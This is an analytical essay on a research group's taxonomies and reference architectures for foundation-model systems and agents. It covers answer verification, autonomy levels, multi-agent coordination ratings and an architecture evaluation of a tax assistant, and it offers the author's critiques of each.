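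The bill of materials, the co-versioning registry and the verifiable credentials that a bill of materials can include all come from this catalogue. The credentials are cryptographically signed evidence that a part meets ethical requirements. The catalogue also has two precedents for the taxonomy's risk assessment: a pattern for repeating risk assessments throughout a system's life, and a validator that keeps checking a running system's outputs. The taxonomy's parallel arrangement, one of the options for combining models that were missing from the first draft, may also come from the catalogue, since it closely matches the "multi-model decision maker" there.

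Some of the reused patterns are less useful when a vendor supplies the model. Many of the catalogue's examples are self-driving vehicles, whose makers can record the data, code and settings used for each version of a model they trained themselves. A customer of a closed model can record little more than its name and version. If the assistant starts getting leave balances wrong after an update, the registry can show that the model changed that day, but probably only the vendor can find out what caused the errors.

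### Checking 5,000 answers a day

In the reference architecture, Lu and colleagues present verification as a choice between responding automatically, with periodic checks, and having a verifier check answers before users receive them. Human verifiers may make the responses more accurate and responsible, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes biased. An AI verifier is limited by the quality of its own knowledge and may be unable to explain its decisions. A hybrid of the two can do better than either but is more complicated to run. (The 2023 draft gives a blockchain smart contract as an example of an AI verifier, although such a contract only applies fixed rules.)

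The group's chatbot for assessing AI risks lets a human expert review and edit GPT-4's answers. That is feasible for a specialist tool with few users. If a person needs two minutes per answer, checking all 5,000 of the employer's daily answers takes 167 hours, the work of about 21 people. Checking a random 5% takes 8.3 hours, about one person's workday.

The sample, however, offers very little protection to the person who receives a wrong answer about their notice period. If 2% of the answers are wrong, that is 100 a day. The reviewer will see about five of them, and the other 95 will reach employees unchecked. The sample is more useful for showing the employer whether the assistant is getting worse. After twenty working days the reviewer will have read 5,000 answers, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

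The employer could get more from the same 8.3 hours by sending the reviewer the riskiest answers, such as those about dismissal or those that lead to a payment. The entropy measure might also help. Olufadewa and colleagues judged 94% of low-entropy answers to be grounded in the documents, while the rate of fabricated content among the highest-entropy answers was 72%. A reviewer who starts with the uncertain answers should therefore find many more errors per hour. Some confident answers will still be wrong, so the reviewer should spend part of the day checking a random sample of them.

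## How the taxonomy was carried into the design of agents

An assistant that books rooms and writes to managers can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers, so its designers have to decide how much of each task to hand over. Lu and colleagues describe three arrangements in their taxonomy. In plain dialogue, the employee prompts every step, asking first for the leave balance, then for a draft email, then for a correction to the draft. With an autonomous agent, such as Auto-GPT or BabyAGI, the employee states only the overall goal, and the agent plans and carries out the steps. A hybrid agent also makes its own plan, but a person confirms it and gives feedback.

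An autonomous agent needs less prompting but may misread what the user wants. Suppose an employee writes that they'd like to start parental leave in June and asks the assistant to sort it out with their manager. They may only want a friendly message that opens the conversation, but an autonomous agent could file a formal application dated 1 June and copy in payroll. In plain dialogue, the employee could have corrected the misunderstanding with one more prompt. A hybrid agent would have listed "submit leave application" as a step, and the employee could have removed it.

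Confirmation only catches mistakes that show up in the plan. An agent might plan to email the manager, which looks fine, and then pick someone who left the post in March. People also stop reading the plans, and an employee who has approved forty sensible ones will probably approve the next without looking at it. For the office assistant, I would ask for confirmation only before steps that are hard to undo, such as sending, paying and filing, and let the agent look things up freely.

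Lu and colleagues also allow for an agent that works out the user's goal from screen recordings, mouse clicks and eye tracking. This could reduce prompting even further, but the agent could also guess wrong more often, and the employer would be recording its staff's screens. The taxonomy lists only lower accuracy as a drawback of autonomy at this point.

### A template for agents

The taxonomy covers agents in a few paragraphs. In *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (2024), Lu, Zhu and colleagues expanded these paragraphs into a reference architecture for agents, based on a review of 57 studies and their own work on a scientific discovery agent and a responsible-AI copilot.

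For the parental leave request, a goal creator would work out what the employee wants. A passive goal creator uses only the typed request, while a proactive one also uses screen activity and other context. Short-term memory is whatever is in the model's context window, including the agent's instructions, recent messages and the state of the task. Long-term memory holds past events and accumulated knowledge outside the window, and the model can use an item only after the agent retrieves it. For example, if the employee mentioned in January that they are sharing the leave with their partner, the agent would have to retrieve that detail for the model to use it in June.

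A single-path planner writes one sequence of steps, while a multi-path planner produces alternatives at each step, such as taking the leave at full pay or spreading it at half pay. The agent can get the whole plan from the model in one call, or call the model again at each step. Repeated calls normally cost more, but they let the agent change the plan if the calendar shows that the manager is away. The agent itself, another agent or a person can criticise the plan before the agent carries it out. The last of these options is the taxonomy's hybrid agent, renamed "human reflection".

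The execution engine carries out the tasks, monitors them, and selects tools or other agents from a registry or marketplace. Agents that work together can vote, take on different roles, or debate until they agree.

Responsible-AI plugins add safeguards to all of these parts. Most of the plugins come from the taxonomy, but the agent can now refuse to run a tool whose bill of materials shows a questionable origin. The black box recorder also covers every component and records times and locations. An agent needs this record more than a chatbot does, because its mistake may have happened partway through a task with many steps.

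Lu and colleagues cite their taxonomy for the challenges of responsible AI, the black box recorder, and the choice between using an external model and building one in-house. For memory, planning and cooperation, they cite the literature on agents. So the taxonomy contributed some of the safeguards and one major decision, but little of the agent's internal design.

They evaluated the architecture by mapping onto it two systems that the taxonomy had already cited, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT. MetaGPT gives each agent its own memory, adds a shared pool, and has its agents cooperate through roles, whereas HuggingGPT has only short-term memory and no role-based cooperation.

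Lu and colleagues conclude that the architecture is "complete and usable" because both agents fit, but the fit does not justify that conclusion. They had built the architecture from published agents, so it would be surprising if two well-known ones did not fit. To test completeness, they would have to look for agents with parts that have no place in the architecture, and to test usability, they would need architects to try designing something with it. Neither agent uses voting, debate, a multi-path planner or a proactive goal creator, so the mapping gives no information about those parts.

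Some of the matches are also generous. HuggingGPT's workflow logs and chat history count as a black box recorder, although the recorder in the architecture is supposed to collect evidence from every component, for example in a log that nobody can alter. According to the text, both agents have guardrails, a recorder and an explainer, but in the accompanying table only MetaGPT has guardrails and only HuggingGPT has a recorder.

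In 2024, Yue Liu, Lu and others turned many of these parts into a catalogue of 18 design patterns, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. Human reflection, for instance, brings the plan closer to what the person wants but takes up their time.

### Rating the options

In August 2024 the group published another taxonomy, *A Taxonomy of Architecture Options for Foundation Model-based Agents* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2024). The first version drew on 68 academic studies, nine reports and white papers, and ten real-world applications. It had twelve branches and a flow chart to guide designers through them.

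This version replaced the choice between dialogue, autonomous and hybrid agents with a finer scale of autonomy, which Zhou and colleagues took from LangChain. At the lowest level, the model makes a single function call, such as looking up a leave balance. The next level is a fixed chain of calls. A router lets the model choose where to send a request, for example to the leave program or the expenses program. In a state machine, the system moves between defined states. For example, a leave application could go from "draft" to "submitted" only after the employee approves it. A fully autonomous agent makes its own decisions and adapts its behaviour. I find this scale more useful than the original three options because an office assistant could use a different level for each job.

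By 2026 Zhou and colleagues had heavily revised the work. The revision covers 66 studies and replaces the flow chart with a matrix. The matrix rates 68 design options from ++ (strong positive) to -- (strong negative) on nine qualities: performance, reliability, robustness, resilience, security, maintainability, responsible AI, usability and compatibility. It does not rate cost, which the 2024 taxonomy compared throughout.

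The revision also drops code repositories, engineering blogs and similar material as evidence, so Zhou and colleagues warn that it may describe academic agents better than industrial ones. They used GPT-4o to help screen papers and did not check a sample of the excluded papers.

Human reflection, for example, gets ++ for reliability, robustness, resilience and responsible AI, and a minus for performance, which fits the idea that a person improves the result but slows things down. For usability it gets "o", which the key defines as "neutral/unspecified", so the reader can't tell whether the studies found no effect or didn't look for one. Being asked to approve every plan surely affects how easy an agent is to use.

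### Thousands of customer reviews

Zhou and colleagues gave the experts who assessed the matrix a practical case. A company wants a team of analyst agents to read thousands of online reviews of a new product and label each one, for example as negative feedback on screen brightness. If one agent fails, the others must carry on, and a developer must be able to find a stalled agent quickly without inspecting all of them. Zhou and colleagues asked the experts which form of coordination presents the hardest trade-off.

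With centralised coordination, one agent or system manages the rest. The matrix gives this a minus for reliability and a plus for maintainability, presumably because everything depends on the coordinator but a developer has only one place to look. Federated coordination, in which each agent manages its own part and communicates with the others, gets the opposite ratings. Fully distributed coordination, which has no coordinator, gets ++ for reliability and a negative rating for maintainability, so it seems to involve the hardest trade-off.

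The matrix shows the conflict clearly, but every option fails one of the two requirements. An experienced developer would probably notice that the reviews are independent, so the agents hardly need to coordinate and could take reviews from an ordinary job queue. If an agent crashed, its review would go back into the queue, and a single dashboard would show which agents had stalled. The queue would need a backup. The company may not need agents either, because it could label each review with one call to a model, or with a conventional classifier if it has enough labelled examples. The 2024 taxonomy puts that question first, and it would have been the better place to start here.

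### Twelve experts and 600 ratings

Twelve experts assessed the revised taxonomy and its matrix. On a scale of 1 to 5, the taxonomy averaged 4.63 for completeness and 4.59 for correctness, and the matrix averaged 4.17 for clarity and 4.58 for utility. Zhou and colleagues describe the clarity score as "exceptional agreement", although it is the lowest of the four and the experts' answers varied most on it.

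These scores are encouraging about the overall layout, but they are very weak evidence that any given plus or minus is right. The matrix contains more than 600 ratings, and the questionnaire listed the expected time for the evaluation as 20 to 40 minutes. An expert who spent the full 40 minutes on the matrix would have had less than four seconds per rating. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not validate individual cells. They derived the ratings from their own reading of the studies, with a second researcher checking, and used the most common result where studies disagreed.

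The experts also commented that some categories overlap, among them reliability, robustness and resilience. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for keeping the three separate, but parts of the matrix suggest otherwise. Centralised coordination has a minus for all three, and fully distributed coordination and human reflection have ++ for all three, so an architect who adds up the pluses would count much the same advantage three times. Several of the experts' suggestions seem well worth adopting, especially adding cost and finding ways to quantify the effects.

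Zhou and colleagues rightly describe the ratings as hypotheses that later studies can test. One of these is the minus that centralised coordination gets for reliability. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several multi-agent arrangements in 180 configurations. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold under centralised coordination. So a coordinator can make a system more reliable by containing wrong answers, but less reliable because the whole system stops if the coordinator crashes. The customer-review case is about crashes, but wrong answers are likely to be the more common problem for agents built on language models.

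The same experiments show that the effect of using several agents depends heavily on the task, so a single symbol in a matrix cannot represent it. Centralised coordination improved results by about 81% on financial analysis, which agents could divide among themselves. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

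### Evaluating one agent

An architect assessing a particular agent needs something more specific than general ratings. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which dates from 2000. In ATAM, evaluators and stakeholders describe concrete situations, then examine how the design would handle each. Rick Kazman, who helped create ATAM, co-wrote the 2025 paper.

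Lu and colleagues argue that the older methods rely on an assumption that fails for agents, namely that evaluators can inspect a system's structure before it runs. An agent may assemble a different set of steps and tools for every request, and may trade cost against convenience without asking anyone. The evaluators therefore focus on the limits on these choices, such as a cap on computing costs or a safe fallback. Because agents also change with feedback, the evaluators keep monitoring risks and revising their scenarios after deployment.

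The method includes eleven general scenarios, one each for accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability. Each scenario specifies an event, who or what causes it, the circumstances, the parts of the agent involved, the desired response and a way to measure that response.

Lu and colleagues tried the method on Luna, an assistant for Australian tax professionals that ran on GPT-4o. In one scenario, a tax professional asks Luna during tax season about capital gains tax on the sale of a rental property. Luna has to find the latest rules and give a relevant answer, with a target of 95% for both accuracy and correct references.

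The evaluation covered seven of the eleven qualities and led to changes in Luna's design. Luna had stored each tax ruling's web page as a single unit, so irrelevant text could distort the search. The team decided to store each question separately. It also extended privacy protection from the user's prompt to every component, and added a memory for feedback and a layer that logs what each component does. To limit costs, the team rejected a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network of relations and would be expensive to keep up to date, and chose to collect new rulings weekly instead of daily.

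This is much closer to how architects work than a table of pluses and minuses, and it considers cost again. But Lu and colleagues give no measurements of Luna before and after the changes, so it is unclear whether the new design met its targets. Two of the nine authors work at Empathetic AI, the company that makes Luna.

The evaluation may also have missed a risk of outdated answers. The team collected the rulings every week but the legislation only once, on the grounds that it had not changed since. To answer faster, the new design reuses earlier answers after checking them against the latest law. If the law changes and nobody collects it again, Luna could check an outdated answer against the old law and reuse it.

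### What lasted, and who used it

Neither version of the agent taxonomy cites the 2024 taxonomy, nor does AgentArcEval. They cite the agent reference architecture, so they draw on the earlier work mostly indirectly. Some of its ideas are still easy to recognise. Zhou and colleagues distinguish "sovereign" models from external ones, with a partly external option in between. In the 2026 matrix, a fully external model gets ++ for performance and compatibility but negative ratings for security and responsible AI, much as Lu and colleagues had argued in 2023. The choice between one model and several also remains, including the option of combining several models' outputs.

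The agent taxonomy keeps almost none of the connector vocabulary. Its first version cites the connector taxonomy of 2000, but only as an example of how software architects use taxonomies, and the revision drops the citation. Part of the idea remains in the "coordinator", an agent that plans the work and delegates it to others. The 2024 taxonomy called this a coordination connector, but the newer term describes a role within a team of agents and has no link to connector theory.

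Outside the group, Bucaioni and colleagues drew on the 2024 taxonomy for their own reference architecture. They too dropped the idea of the model as a connector.
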